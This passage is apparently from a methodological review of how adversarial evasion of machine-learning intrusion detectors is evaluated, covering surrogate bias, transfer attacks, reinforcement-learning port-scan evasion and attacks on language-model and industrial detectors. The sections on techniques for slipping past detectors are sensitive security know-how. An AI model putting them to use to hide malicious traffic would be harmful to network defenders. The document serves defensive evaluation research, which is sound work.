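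In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) also used different attacks on different models. They attacked a neural network with the one-step gradient method and a random forest with ZOO, which had failed against Silva and colleagues' tree ensemble. Under attack, the network's accuracy was 72.0% and the forest's was 79.5%, but this difference may reflect the attacks as much as the models.

A support vector machine (86.5%) and logistic regression (86.0%) scored highest, above the proposed defence (84.5%), but neither attack targeted these two models. The support vector machine's accuracy, precision and F1 score are also exactly what a detector would get by giving every flow the same label if 86.5% of the flows had that label, so its high accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

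### Surviving a white-box attack

Only an exhaustive white-box search would justify Raj and colleagues' claim that models that withstand white-box attacks must also resist black-box ones. The same is true of He and colleagues' claim that white-box attacks give an upper bound on vulnerability.

Raj and colleagues ran only two gradient methods on each network and left query attacks to future work. Their results therefore don't establish how well the networks would resist query attacks, which can find evasions that gradient methods miss, as Zaro's results showed.

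An evaluator can reduce the problem by running both kinds of attack and counting a flow as caught only if the detector catches every altered version of it. The resulting detection rate can't be higher than the rate under any single attack.

### One attacker for every detector

A single model-agnostic attacker removes many of these differences. In a shared-example attack like Alatawi's, the attacker's access, budget, number of steps and programming errors are the same for every detector, as long as the evaluator makes the flows without using any of the detectors being compared.

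In such a test, the attacker does not search for a particular detector's weaknesses. If one detector catches 80% of the altered flows and another catches 70% at the same false-positive rate, the 10-point difference comes from how the detectors respond to those flows. It may partly reflect how well each detector did before the flows were altered, so the evaluator should report those rates too. The evaluator can also count the flows that only one detector caught, and other researchers can add a new detector later without repeating the attack.

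However, the same flows may be close to the best attack on one detector and almost harmless to another. In Li's study, flows made on an XGBoost surrogate fooled a neural-network detector only 0.8% to 6.4% of the time on four of the five datasets. Li says this is probably because the attack transfers poorly from trees to neural networks, not because the detector is especially resistant, and bases the main conclusions on a comparison with another tree ensemble instead. A shared attack therefore favours detectors that differ from its surrogate in ways that hinder transfer.

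Uesato and colleagues note that even an unlimited search on a surrogate model may never find the target model's weaknesses. One of the models they tested lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack, but a stronger attack could fool it on every image.

A shared query attack has a similar problem, even though it adapts to each target. Li, Akil and Bertino used MalGuise, which rewrites malicious programs and checks the detector's score after each change. It evaded one neural-network detector more than 90% of the time, but their own undefended detector only 13% of the time. They suggest that their detector's design works as an implicit defence, partly because small changes to a program give the search little signal to follow. The success rate doesn't show how many of the programs that failed to evade their detector are hard to disguise, and how many have an easy disguise that the search missed.

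A shared attack can therefore show which detector catches more of a given set of flows or does better against a given attack procedure. An evaluator needs an upper bound on the search gap to show which detector would do better against the best possible attack.

#### Limiting the gap with proof

An exact search can provide that limit. Suppose a solver proves that no permitted change hides at least a share *L*(*f*) of the malicious flows. Any actual attack gives an upper bound, so

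*L*(*f*) ≤ *D*\*(*f*) ≤ *D*<sub>A</sub>(*f*).

Detector *f*<sub>1</sub> is certainly more robust than *f*<sub>2</sub> on the tested flows if *L*(*f*<sub>1</sub>) > *D*<sub>A</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>). This requires a proof only for *f*<sub>1</sub>, as in Zaro's comparison of trees and networks.

Raj and colleagues include a score called CLEVER among their certified robustness metrics, though they acknowledge that it gives estimates, not guarantees. Their formula for it calculates the average distance between pairs of flows in the same class. Because the formula doesn't use a detector, it gives the same value for all three models and puts no limit on their search gaps.

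Proofs can also leave close comparisons undecided. At Zaro's largest budget, the exact search gave ranges for the forest and XGBoost that meet at 99.3% after rounding, so they don't clearly establish which model was more robust.

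## How the surrogate biases a shared attack

Most evaluators who run a shared attack make the altered flows on a surrogate, which favours detectors that don't share its weaknesses. The bias is greatest when the surrogate is also one of the detectors being compared. Alatawi made every altered flow on one neural network and then ranked that network alongside fourteen other detectors, to which the attack was only transferred. The published detection rates combine altered and unaltered malicious flows, but the paper also gives the size of each group, so the rates for altered flows alone can be calculated. The surrogate missed about 82% of them, the random forest 71%, a second neural network 32% and LightGBM 25%.

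These figures also show that model type is a poor guide to which detectors benefit from the choice of surrogate. The forest works quite differently from the surrogate but did almost as badly, while the second neural network did much better.

### How much of an attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive an approximate formula for the effect of a transferred attack. The attacker wants to raise the target's loss, and for a small change the rise depends on the target's gradient *g*. The attacker doesn't know *g*, so they follow the surrogate's gradient *ĝ* instead. If the budget ε caps the straight-line length of the change, the attacker moves a distance ε in the direction of *ĝ*, and the target's loss rises by about

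Δℓ ≈ ε (*ĝ* · *g*) / ‖*ĝ*‖ = ε ‖*g*‖ cos θ,

where ‖*g*‖ is the size of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine, called the gradient alignment, is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack makes the flow look more malicious to the target. An attacker with a copy of the target could raise its loss by ε‖*g*‖, so the alignment is the fraction of the best small attack that carries over.

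Suppose a surrogate's gradient is (4, 3) for a flow's rate and size, and the attacker's budget is 1. The attacker raises the rate by 0.8 and the size by 0.6. The table shows the effect on two invented detectors of the same type.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (8, −6) |
| Size of gradient | 5 | 10 |
| Alignment with surrogate | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Rise in loss, shared attack | 4.8 | 2.8 |
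| Rise in loss, best attack | 5 | 10 |

The shared attack does more damage to C than to D, but an attack made for each detector would do twice as much damage to D as to C. The distortion is larger if the budget caps each feature separately, because the attacker then uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient and raises both features by 1. This produces the largest possible rise on C, which is 7, but a rise of only 2 out of a possible 14 on D.

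The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable only for small changes or smooth models. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes across model types. In their tests on handwritten digits, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest model to fool. The formula can therefore explain why one surrogate works better than another against a given detector, but it can't be used to judge whether a neural network is more robust than a support vector machine.

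In the same tests, the surrogates and targets had separate training sets of 5,900 images. The better a surrogate's gradient matched the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to the effect of a direct one. Simple surrogates, whose training penalized complexity, worked best on average, even with only a fifth of their training data. A complex model's loss has many small peaks that depend on its training data, and an attack that stops at one of them may have no effect on another model.

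#### Transfer to trees

Attacks can transfer to trees, although the formula predicts that they won't because a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Demontis and colleagues used random forests only as targets, and small changes made on most other models caused the forests to misclassify digit images. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack changed almost every pixel, so it probably crossed a threshold somewhere on every path through the trees.

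The forests were much harder to fool in a test on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features, which left many trees unaffected. For a forest, how many features change and where its thresholds lie matter more than the direction of a gradient. This may help explain why the random forest did so badly in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, where an attack on a neural network could alter all 30 features.

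Studies of other kinds of data have also found strong transfer to trees. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019), 86.1% of the altered loan applications that fooled a neural network also fooled a random forest. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that, of several types of model, a decision tree was the easiest to fool, at rates of 47% to 89% depending on the surrogate, and a deep neural network was the hardest. But Zhang, Han and colleagues rarely fooled XGBoost with traffic they had altered using a neural network as the surrogate. How well a neural network works as a surrogate for trees therefore depends on the models, the data and the attack.

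### Seven language models and one tree surrogate

Li's study of language-model detectors uses XGBoost, a tree ensemble, as the surrogate. For each of five datasets, Li trained a surrogate, altered flows to fool it, and gave the same altered flows to every detector. The attack changed only features that the sender of the traffic controls directly. The targets were seven language models, LightGBM and a three-layer neural network. Li excluded any language model that did too poorly on a dataset's unaltered flows, leaving four to seven per dataset.

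The main attack estimates the surrogate's gradient by changing each feature very slightly and recording the effect on the loss. It then takes 20 steps in the direction that raises the loss. The table shows the average success rate over budgets from 0.01 to 0.50, counting any wrong label as a success.

| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network | Average of LightGBM and network | Language models ÷ LightGBM |
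|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.286 | 0.320 | 0.009 | 0.165 | 0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.293 | 0.327 | 0.064 | 0.196 | 0.9 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.691 | 0.478 | 0.222 | 0.350 | 1.4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.540 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 7.2 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.308 | 0.441 | 0.039 | 0.240 | 0.70 |

The language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 but 0.70 times as vulnerable on HIKARI-2021. The HIKARI-2021 result depended on treating both kinds of detector alike, because LightGBM's rate rose to 0.441 once Li restricted the attack on it to the 25 features used against the language models.

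The neural network looks by far the most robust. Li's explanation, that attacks transfer poorly from trees to neural networks, is plausible. But Li didn't attack the network directly or with flows made on another neural network, so the study can't show how robust the network is.

Averaging the network with LightGBM turns this uncertainty into a misleading result. On HIKARI-2021, the average is 0.240, which makes the language models look more vulnerable than conventional detectors, even though LightGBM alone was more vulnerable than the language models. The same reversal happens on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, so the language models do worse than the average on all five datasets. Li reports a *p*-value of 0.031 for this pattern, which is the chance that five coin tosses all come up heads (1/32). The test doesn't distinguish between weak language models and a weak attack on the network.

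#### The search method matters too

Li ran two other searches on the same surrogate. One estimates the gradient by changing all controllable features at once in random directions. The other is a greedy search that repeatedly changes whichever single feature raises the surrogate's loss most. Each cell in the next table gives the average success rate against the language models, followed by the rate against LightGBM.

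| Dataset | Main attack | Random directions | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.11 / 0.20 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.29 / 0.33 | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.63 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.54 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.31 / 0.44 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.03 / 0.19 |

With random directions, the language models were only 2.6 times as vulnerable as LightGBM on RT-IoT2022, and the two were about equally vulnerable on CIC-IDS-2018. Under the greedy search, the language models were never clearly more vulnerable. The 7.2 figure is therefore specific to one search method as well as one surrogate.

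The main attack may have been weak against trees. It changes each feature by only 0.001 to estimate the gradient, and a change that small rarely crosses a threshold. The same problem made the ZOO attack ineffective against XGBoost in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests. The random-direction search uses changes about ten times as large.

#### How much of the effect is transfer?

Some of the language models' errors had little to do with the surrogate. Li tested LLaMA3-8B on flows with random changes of the same size as the attack's. On RT-IoT2022, the random changes succeeded at a rate of 0.452, compared with 0.607 for the attack, so about three quarters of the attack's success needed no surrogate. On HIKARI-2021, the rates were 0.089 for the random changes and 0.126 for the attack. The main results give a much higher attack success rate for the same model on HIKARI-2021, 0.458, and Li doesn't explain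 the difference.

The surrogate's choice of features helped only when the model received the flows in its usual prompt format. When Li presented the same features in JSON, a common data format, random changes did at least as well as the attack on both datasets.

The language models' error rate also depended little on the budget. On RT-IoT2022, it was 0.466 at a budget of 0.01 and 0.583 at 0.50. Li suggests that a small change to a number can alter several of the text fragments that a language model reads. Some altered flows contained fractional packet counts, which real traffic can't have. On NSL-KDD, rounding such features to whole numbers cut the attack's success rate by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 and above.

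An operator would still want to know that random changes can cause a detector to make errors. But an evaluator who attributes all of these errors to transfer would overestimate how much the language models have in common with the surrogate. As a simple control, an evaluator can test every detector with random changes of the same size.

### Agreement between surrogate and target

Li measures the similarity of two detectors by their prediction agreement, the fraction of flows they label the same. The surrogate's agreement was 0.89 to 0.98 with LightGBM, 0.81 to 0.88 with the neural network, and only 0.25 to 0.68 with the language models.

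Agreement was related to which search worked best. The two searches that change many features at once beat the greedy search against every language model, and in nine of the ten tests on LightGBM and the neural network. The exception was LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018, where agreement was 0.98. The greedy search's success rate there was 0.63, ahead of the main attack's 0.48 and level with the random-direction search. Li explains that greedy changes exploit the exact position of the surrogate's thresholds, which helps only if the target is almost the same model. This makes sense, but a single exception can't show how much agreement the greedy search needs to do well.

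Agreement was much worse at predicting how often an attack succeeds. The language models agreed with the surrogate least, yet they were fooled far more often than the neural network. Even LightGBM alone showed no clear relationship between agreement and success. Its agreement was 0.93 on RT-IoT2022 and 0.90 on HIKARI-2021, but the main attack's success rate was 0.075 on the first and 0.441 on the second.

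One reason is that agreement partly measures accuracy. Two accurate detectors agree on most flows because both are right, even if they rely on different features, while a poor detector disagrees with an accurate surrogate simply because it makes more mistakes. Agreement on unaltered flows is also weak evidence of how two detectors respond once an attacker has changed the flows.

### A check with three surrogates

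Li repeated the main attack with two more surrogates, a neural network and logistic regression (a simple linear classifier). The check covered eight combinations of dataset and language model, at budgets of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. The average success rates were 0.501 for XGBoost, 0.496 for the neural network and 0.505 for logistic regression.

Some differences between surrogates are larger than the averages show. Against Qwen3-8B on RT-IoT2022, for instance, the XGBoost surrogate reached 0.594 and logistic regression 0.404. But flows from each of the three surrogates fooled every language model in the check at least a quarter of the time, so these models' errors don't depend on a tree surrogate.

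However, all eight targets were language models. Li didn't test LightGBM or the neural-network detector with the new surrogates, so the check doesn't show whether the comparison between detectors would stay the same. The neural network might be much easier to fool with flows made on another neural network, and LightGBM's rate could rise or fall. The averages would also be similar if language models make many errors under almost any change.

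### When a defence learns the surrogate

Surrogate bias can also make a defence look better than it is. Alatawi trained an ensemble of LightGBM models on altered flows and reduced the average attack success rate to 0.03. The training and test flows were different but came from the same surrogate and eight attacks. A separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a flow, so the attacks leave recognizable traces. The defended ensemble may have learned to recognize these traces rather than become harder to evade.

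Li obtained similar results by making altered flows a quarter of LightGBM's training data. The attack's success rate fell by at least 97% on two datasets, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered traffic. An evaluator can test whether such an improvement extends beyond one surrogate by generating the test flows with a model that played no part in the training.

Even a defence that doesn't learn from altered flows can work for one detector and fail for another. Li rounded the controllable features to steps of 0.05, which removes small changes. At a budget of 0.05, this cut the attack's success rate against LightGBM by about 60% on RT-IoT2022 and 57% on HIKARI-2021. It cut the rate against one language model by only 7% on RT-IoT2022 and raised the rate against another by 14% on HIKARI-2021.

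### Ways to reduce the bias

An evaluator can generate a separate set of adversarial flows on each of several surrogates and judge every detector by its lowest detection rate across the sets. Of the measured rates, the lowest is closest to the detector's rate under the best attack. The next table gives invented detection rates for two detectors.

| | Flows made on a tree ensemble | Flows made on a neural network | Average | Lowest |
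|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree detector | 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 60% |
| Neural detector | 95% | 55% | 75% | 55% |

The neural detector leads by 35 points with only the tree surrogate and trails by 30 with only the neural surrogate. It is still slightly ahead on average because the average includes the tree surrogate's weak attack, but the tree detector leads by 5 points on the lowest rate. That lead is small enough that a better attack could erase it.

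The lowest rate is a fair measure only if the surrogates are balanced. In a test with six tree surrogates and one neural network, tree detectors would face attacks from six similar models and neural detectors from only one. A better design uses the same number of surrogates from each family of detectors in the comparison and spends the same effort on each. The surrogates should also be separate models from the detectors, so that no detector is tested on flows crafted against itself.

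This design takes more computing time, especially for language models. None of Li's three surrogates was a language model, although language models outnumbered conventional detectors among the targets on every dataset. A surrogate from the same family as the target also does not guarantee a strong attack. In tests by Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, attacks transferred poorly from a multilayer perceptron to a convolutional network.

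Newer models called tabular foundation models could make it easier to add surrogates, because they can classify new data from a set of labelled examples without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) studied models of this kind that were pre-trained on large amounts of artificial tabular data. Attacks made on them transferred to random forests and XGBoost, but less well to neural networks designed for tables. The models accept at most 500 features, which ruled out a botnet dataset with 756, and the researchers couldn't use more than 10,000 labelled examples.

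Another option is to combine several models into one surrogate, as Zhang, Han and colleagues did with neural networks and trees. The evaluation can still use one set of flows for all detectors. But a change that has to fool every model in the surrogate may be less effective against each one than a change made for that model alone.

An evaluator can also train the surrogate to imitate the target. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detection, trains a neural network on the target forest's predicted labels. This is useful for attacking one detector, but a comparison would need a separate surrogate for each detector, so the detectors would no longer be tested on the same flows. The attacker would also need the target's predictions, which most shared attacks assume are unavailable.

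Choosing one especially good surrogate is difficult. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests whether attacks made on more robust surrogates transfer better, using 68 defended image classifiers. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks, so robustness was not a reliable guide. Demontis and colleagues' preference for simple surrogates is better supported, but it concerns the average over many targets, and a surrogate that is strong on average can still favour one detector over another.

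Transfer rates also depend on what counts as a success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that some surrogates gave very high transfer rates between image classifiers when the budget was large and any wrong label counted. The rates fell substantially when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, even though it often still succeeded on the surrogate. For an intrusion detector, the equivalent is to count only malicious flows that it labels benign.

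#### Predicting transfer in advance

If evaluators could measure how well an attack will transfer, they could correct for the bias or at least report it. Gradient alignment is the best-founded measure. It requires the target's gradient, which an attacker may lack but an evaluator with all the detectors can compute. If alignment is low, a detector's good result may be due to the choice of surrogate. However, the measure doesn't work for trees, which are among the most common intrusion detectors.

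Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, propose a score that works for any pair of models and say it is highly correlated with actual success rates. The score is a weighted sum of the overlap between the two models' features, the similarity of their settings, and the similarity of their training data. But the paper reports results for only one pair, a neural-network surrogate and a random forest, which isn't enough to show a correlation or determine three weights.

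The parts of the score have problems too. The paper reports a feature overlap of 1.0, but the surrogate used only four of the forest's six features, which gives 0.67 by the paper's own formula. The paper also reports a settings similarity of −0.61, but the meaning of this number is unclear because a forest's settings, such as its number of trees, have no counterpart in a neural network. Under the attack, the forest no longer detected any of the denial-of-service traffic.

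Until a better measure exists, an evaluator can test a suspicious lead by attacking the leading detector directly, or by making flows on a similar model trained on separate data. If the success rate against Li's neural network stayed near 0.01 under such attacks, that would be evidence of real resistance. A sharp rise would confirm that using a tree surrogate had hidden the network's weaknesses.

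## Which findings carry over to other detectors

A study in which an attack evades a detector may contain four findings: that a weakness exists, how large it is, how the detector ranks against others, and which features cause the problem. The existence of a weakness usually carries over to other learned detectors. The other three depend much more on the particular detector, attack and data.

### Whether a weakness exists

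North and colleagues tested whether detectors that catch ordinary port scans also catch an attacker who adapts. A port scan probes a computer to find which of its ports, or network entry points, accept connections. The researchers trained XGBoost, a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) on the same data and ran them on the Raspberry Pi. Against a standard scanning tool, the three caught 99.8%, 98.0% and 91.1% of the scan, respectively.

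The attacker was a program that learned by trial and error which timing and form of probe the detector would label normal. The table gives the percentage of probes that evaded detection in the last 50 of 500 rounds, with 20 probes per round. Each figure is the mean of three runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

| Detector | Features hidden | Top 20 visible | All 154 visible |
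|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.9 ± 2.8 | 61.9 ± 19.0 | 76.9 ± 2.3 |
| 1D-CNN | 84.3 ± 12.3 | 84.9 ± 3.9 | 98.1 ± 0.4 |
| MLP | 97.6 ± 1.8 | 96.3 ± 0.5 | 98.3 ± 1.8 |

Most probes got past every detector at every level of visibility. The nine results are not fully independent, though, because the attackers often took the same actions against different detectors. With the features hidden, two of the three random seeds produced identical actions against every detector, so those results mostly show how three detectors respond to the same probes. With all features visible, the actions matched almost half the time in one run. When each attacker saw its own detector's top 20 features, the actions matched only 10% to 12% of the time, so these results are the best evidence that the attackers found different ways to evade different detectors. The overlap weakens any claim that a finding is specific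 to one detector, but each detector did label the probes normal.

Detectors for quite different data have similar weaknesses. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors that look for anomalies in the sensor readings of industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and valves. The readings came from a real water-treatment test plant and a simulated water-distribution network. The paper's query attack shifts the readings of related sensors together, keeps them within their valid ranges, and chooses the shifts that change the most labels. Under this attack, ten of the 14 detectors caught almost no malicious activity, including a convolutional network that had caught 99% beforehand.

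The other four are weak evidence of resistance, because the attack also altered normal readings to cause false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues say that a support vector machine kept some robustness, but it caught every attack only because it flagged every reading. A neural network that smooths its input caught 98% of attacks, up from 85%, but the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 96% to 27%.

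Some detectors resist every change within a given budget, as Zaro proved for nearly all the flows tested on a random forest. A weakness in one detector is therefore a good reason to test another for it, but doesn't prove that the other has it.

### How large the weakness is

Alatawi compared fifteen detectors using the same features, training data and altered flows, but the share of altered flows they missed ranged from about 25% to 82%. The differences were large even among boosted trees, which are ensembles where each new tree is trained to correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

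| Boosted-tree detector | Altered flows missed |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 25% |
| Gradient boosting | 44% |
| AdaBoost | 45% |
| XGBoost | 52% |
| CatBoost | 63% |

Rounding in Alatawi's published detection rates could shift these shares by a point or two. Gradient boosting, XGBoost and CatBoost each had 100 trees with a maximum depth of three, yet their results differ by up to 19 points. An operator therefore can't estimate how large a weakness is from the model type alone.

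Transfer also depends on the attack. Three of Alatawi's eight attacks transferred consistently well, with median success rates of 0.82 to 0.88 across the detectors: the one-step gradient method, projected gradient descent, and DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route across the surrogate's decision boundary. HopSkipJump averaged 0.53 and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also looks for small changes, averaged 0.47. Both varied more between detectors. A flow that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary is less likely to cross another detector's, which may explain part of the difference, although DeepFool transferred well despite looking for small changes.

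#### The effect of a better search

In the port-scan study, the attacker's learning method affected the result as much as the detector did. North and colleagues also tried a much simpler learner, a multi-armed bandit, which doesn't use the features and keeps an average reward for each of the 1,250 actions. It evaded XGBoost with 97.4% of its probes, the 1D-CNN with 99.8% and the MLP with 98.1%, though they ran it only once per detector.

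An attacker who can see the features can still ignore them and use the simpler method. The 61.9% and 76.9% evasion rates against XGBoost therefore understate its weakness by roughly 36 and 21 points. They reflect the more complex learner's poor use of the extra information, not any protection from visible features. Evasion in the three runs with 20 visible features ranged from 37.8% to 84.2%. When the researchers repeated the best run with a version of the learner that corrects a known tendency to overrate actions, evasion fell to 46.2%.

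In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh and colleagues compared a query attack, which gets the detector's label for every probe, with attacks that relied on a surrogate. For each detector, they trained up to three neural networks of increasing complexity, stopping once one agreed with the detector on more than 95% of its labels, and then ran gradient attacks on the chosen network. The query attack did more damage to most detectors. They attribute this to its direct access to the detector's labels and to the way it keeps related sensors consistent, but they didn't test how much each contributed.

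#### Evasion that achieves nothing

Some of the activity counted in a high evasion rate may be useless to an attacker. North and colleagues examined the replies to 32,500 probes from their additional runs. One of the five kinds of probe drew the same reply all 5,940 times, whether the log recorded the port as open or closed, so an attacker would learn nothing about the target from it. The other four kinds drew different replies from different ports.

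The attackers often chose the useless kind of action because their reward depended only on evasion. In the run the researchers analysed in detail, it made up 73% of the actions against XGBoost with 20 features visible and 61% with all of them visible. It also made up 72% of the actions against the 1D-CNN with all features visible, where that detector had its highest evasion rate. This evidence comes mainly from the test system's logs, which contained at least one error, but it suggests that much of the 98.1% evasion would not have helped anyone scan a network.

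*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* reports a similar problem in cars, where an attacker can inject false messages into the internal network. Some attacks evaded detection only by changing the false signal until it resembled a normal one, and the altered messages lost their intended effect.

### Moving an attack to another detector

North and colleagues froze five of their trained attackers and ran each against a detector it had not trained on, for 25 rounds.

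| Trained against | Tested against | Features visible | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1D-CNN | None | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 1D-CNN | 20 | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 1D-CNN | All | 96.8% |
| 1D-CNN | XGBoost | All | 65.0% |
| MLP | XGBoost | 20 | 0.4% |

Attackers trained on XGBoost seem to transfer well to other detectors, while XGBoost seems hard for attackers trained on other detectors to attack. But the five tests used only one random seed and were not all set up the same way. The attacker that saw no features could only repeat a single action once the researchers had frozen it, so its result reflects one kind of probe, not a strategy learned from XGBoost. When 20 features were visible, the researchers gave the attacker the new detector's top 20 instead of the ones it had trained with. These unfamiliar inputs may explain why the MLP attacker failed, although the XGBoost attacker coped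 with the same kind of switch.

Only the two tests with all features visible compare both directions under the same conditions. The difference between their success rates, 96.8% and 65.0%, is still large, but it comes from one trained attacker in each direction. Attackers trained directly on XGBoost with all features visible averaged 76.9%, so the transferred attacker's 65.0% is most of what direct training achieved.

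Ghosh and colleagues tested whether readings altered to attack one industrial detector transfer to another, using four pairs of detectors. In three pairs, both detectors received the data in windows of four consecutive readings, and the transfer rates were 0.74 to 0.96 for the query attack and 0.51 to 0.90 for a one-step gradient attack. In the fourth pair, the researchers attacked a decision tree that used such windows and tested the altered readings on a convolutional network that read one moment at a time. The transfer rate was only 0.1214 for both attacks, and the researchers conclude that transfer breaks down when detectors handle time differently.

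This number has another possible explanation. The support vector machine that flagged every reading was correct 12.14% of the time, so 12.14% of the readings in that dataset belonged to attacks. The transfer rate counts false alarms as well as missed attacks. If the convolutional network had labelled every altered reading normal, it would have missed all the attacks, raised no false alarms, and produced an error rate of exactly 0.1214. The alterations that appear to have failed could therefore have hidden every attack from the network. A separate count of missed attacks would show whether they did.

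### How detectors rank

In the port-scan study, the MLP had the highest evasion rate under the main learner at every level of feature visibility, though its lead over the 1D-CNN was negligible when all features were visible. XGBoost was easier to evade than the 1D-CNN when the features were hidden, but much harder when some or all were visible. With hidden features, switching to the simpler learner moved the 1D-CNN from the lowest evasion rate of the three to the highest. Its results under the main learner varied widely between runs, so part of this reversal may be due to chance.

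Alatawi proposes a single score for ranking detectors, the Robustness Index:

RI = (BA + F1 − ASR + 1) / 3.

BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on malicious flows and its accuracy on benign flows. F1 is the F1 score averaged over the two classes, and ASR is the attack success rate. The test set for BA and F1 contains both altered and unaltered flows. The index runs from 0 to 1, and LightGBM ranks first among the undefended detectors.

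The index measures general accuracy as much as resistance to evasion. In Alatawi's results, XGBoost scores about 0.74 and a simple linear classifier about 0.73, although XGBoost missed 52% of the altered flows and the linear classifier only 37%. A detector that raised an alert on every flow would score about 0.58 on this test set, above linear discriminant analysis at 0.54. The score also depends on how many altered flows the evaluator includes, so values from different studies aren't comparable. Alatawi does recommend reporting the index together with its component measures.

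#### Whether a defence keeps its rank

The best defence in Alatawi's study also depended on the attack. The next table gives the attacks' success rates against three defences: an ordinary ensemble, individual models trained partly on altered flows, and a LightGBM ensemble trained partly on altered flows.

| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Individual models, altered training flows | LightGBM ensemble, altered training flows |
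|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 |
| One-step gradient | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest change to any feature kept small | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 |

The LightGBM ensemble also reduced the success rates of the other attacks to zero, except for ZOO, which still succeeded 27% of the time. The mean success rate of 0.03 is therefore an average of ZOO's rate and seven zeros. The paper gives two figures for the mean before the defence, 0.41 and 0.56, and the second fits the published detection rates and the average Robustness Index of 0.68. The improvement is large using either figure, but only for flows from the surrogate and attacks used in training. The index's rise to 0.98 is hard to interpret because the defended ensemble sorted flows into three classes, including one for altered attacks, while the undefended detectors used two.

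Training on altered data can help one detector and not another. In *FEVA-ICS*, a decision tree trained this way caught 37% of attacks under the query attack, while the ordinary version caught none. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, caught none with or without the additional training.

### Which features cause it

Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because different models learn to rely on the same fragile features. They conclude that developers of intrusion detectors should care more about choosing good features than about improving the model.

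They call a feature non-robust if it is both important and sensitive. They measure importance with Shapley values, which average how much a feature improves predictions when added to different combinations of the others. A feature is sensitive if an attack that changes only that feature often succeeds. For example, all the malicious flows in their data fell into one narrow range of a timing feature, while benign flows were spread over the whole scale. A small change therefore moves a malicious flow to where the model has seen only benign traffic. Any model trained on this data could learn the same weak rule, so the explanation is plausible.

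The researchers tested it in three ways. When they removed the non-robust features, their attack almost stopped working. When they trained detectors on non-robust features alone, accuracy stayed high, so good accuracy doesn't show that a detector relies on sound evidence. They also compared five models and found that attacks transferred better between models whose sets of non-robust features, *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub>, overlapped more. They measured the overlap as

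|*S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub>| / |*S*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *S*<sub>2</sub>|,

the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

The removal test is partly circular, because the researchers had used attack success to decide which features were non-robust. Removing the features that an attack exploits is bound to weaken it, as Han and colleagues also found with Kitsune, but another attack might exploit different features. Overlap is also an imprecise predictor of attack success. For one neural-network surrogate, the success rate was 35% against a model with an overlap of 0.42 and 92% against one with an overlap of 0.50.

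Changing the model while keeping the features the same tests the claim that features matter more than the model. Zhang and colleagues did this with an attack that used a neural network as the surrogate. The attack fooled other neural networks about half the time on average but almost never fooled XGBoost. Alatawi's fifteen detectors also shared their features and still differed by 57 points. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who knew 40% of the features fooled a random forest 99.85% of the time but a recurrent network called FS-Net only 56.85% of the time.

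Attackers who knew which features were fragile still needed a good surrogate. Concentrating the attack on those features raised transfer by an average of 30% when the surrogate combined several models. When the surrogate was a single neural network, it made little difference against ordinary classifiers but helped considerably against anomaly detectors.

Two models that rely on the same fragile features may share a weakness, but models given the same features don't necessarily rely on the same ones. In the port-scan study, XGBoost and the 1D-CNN had only six of their top 20 features in common, yet an attacker trained on XGBoost with 20 visible features evaded the 1D-CNN almost every time. The researchers ranked features by importance alone, so this result doesn't directly test Zhang and colleagues' explanation. But it does show that a list of important features can be a poor guide to whether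 an attack will transfer.

### After retraining

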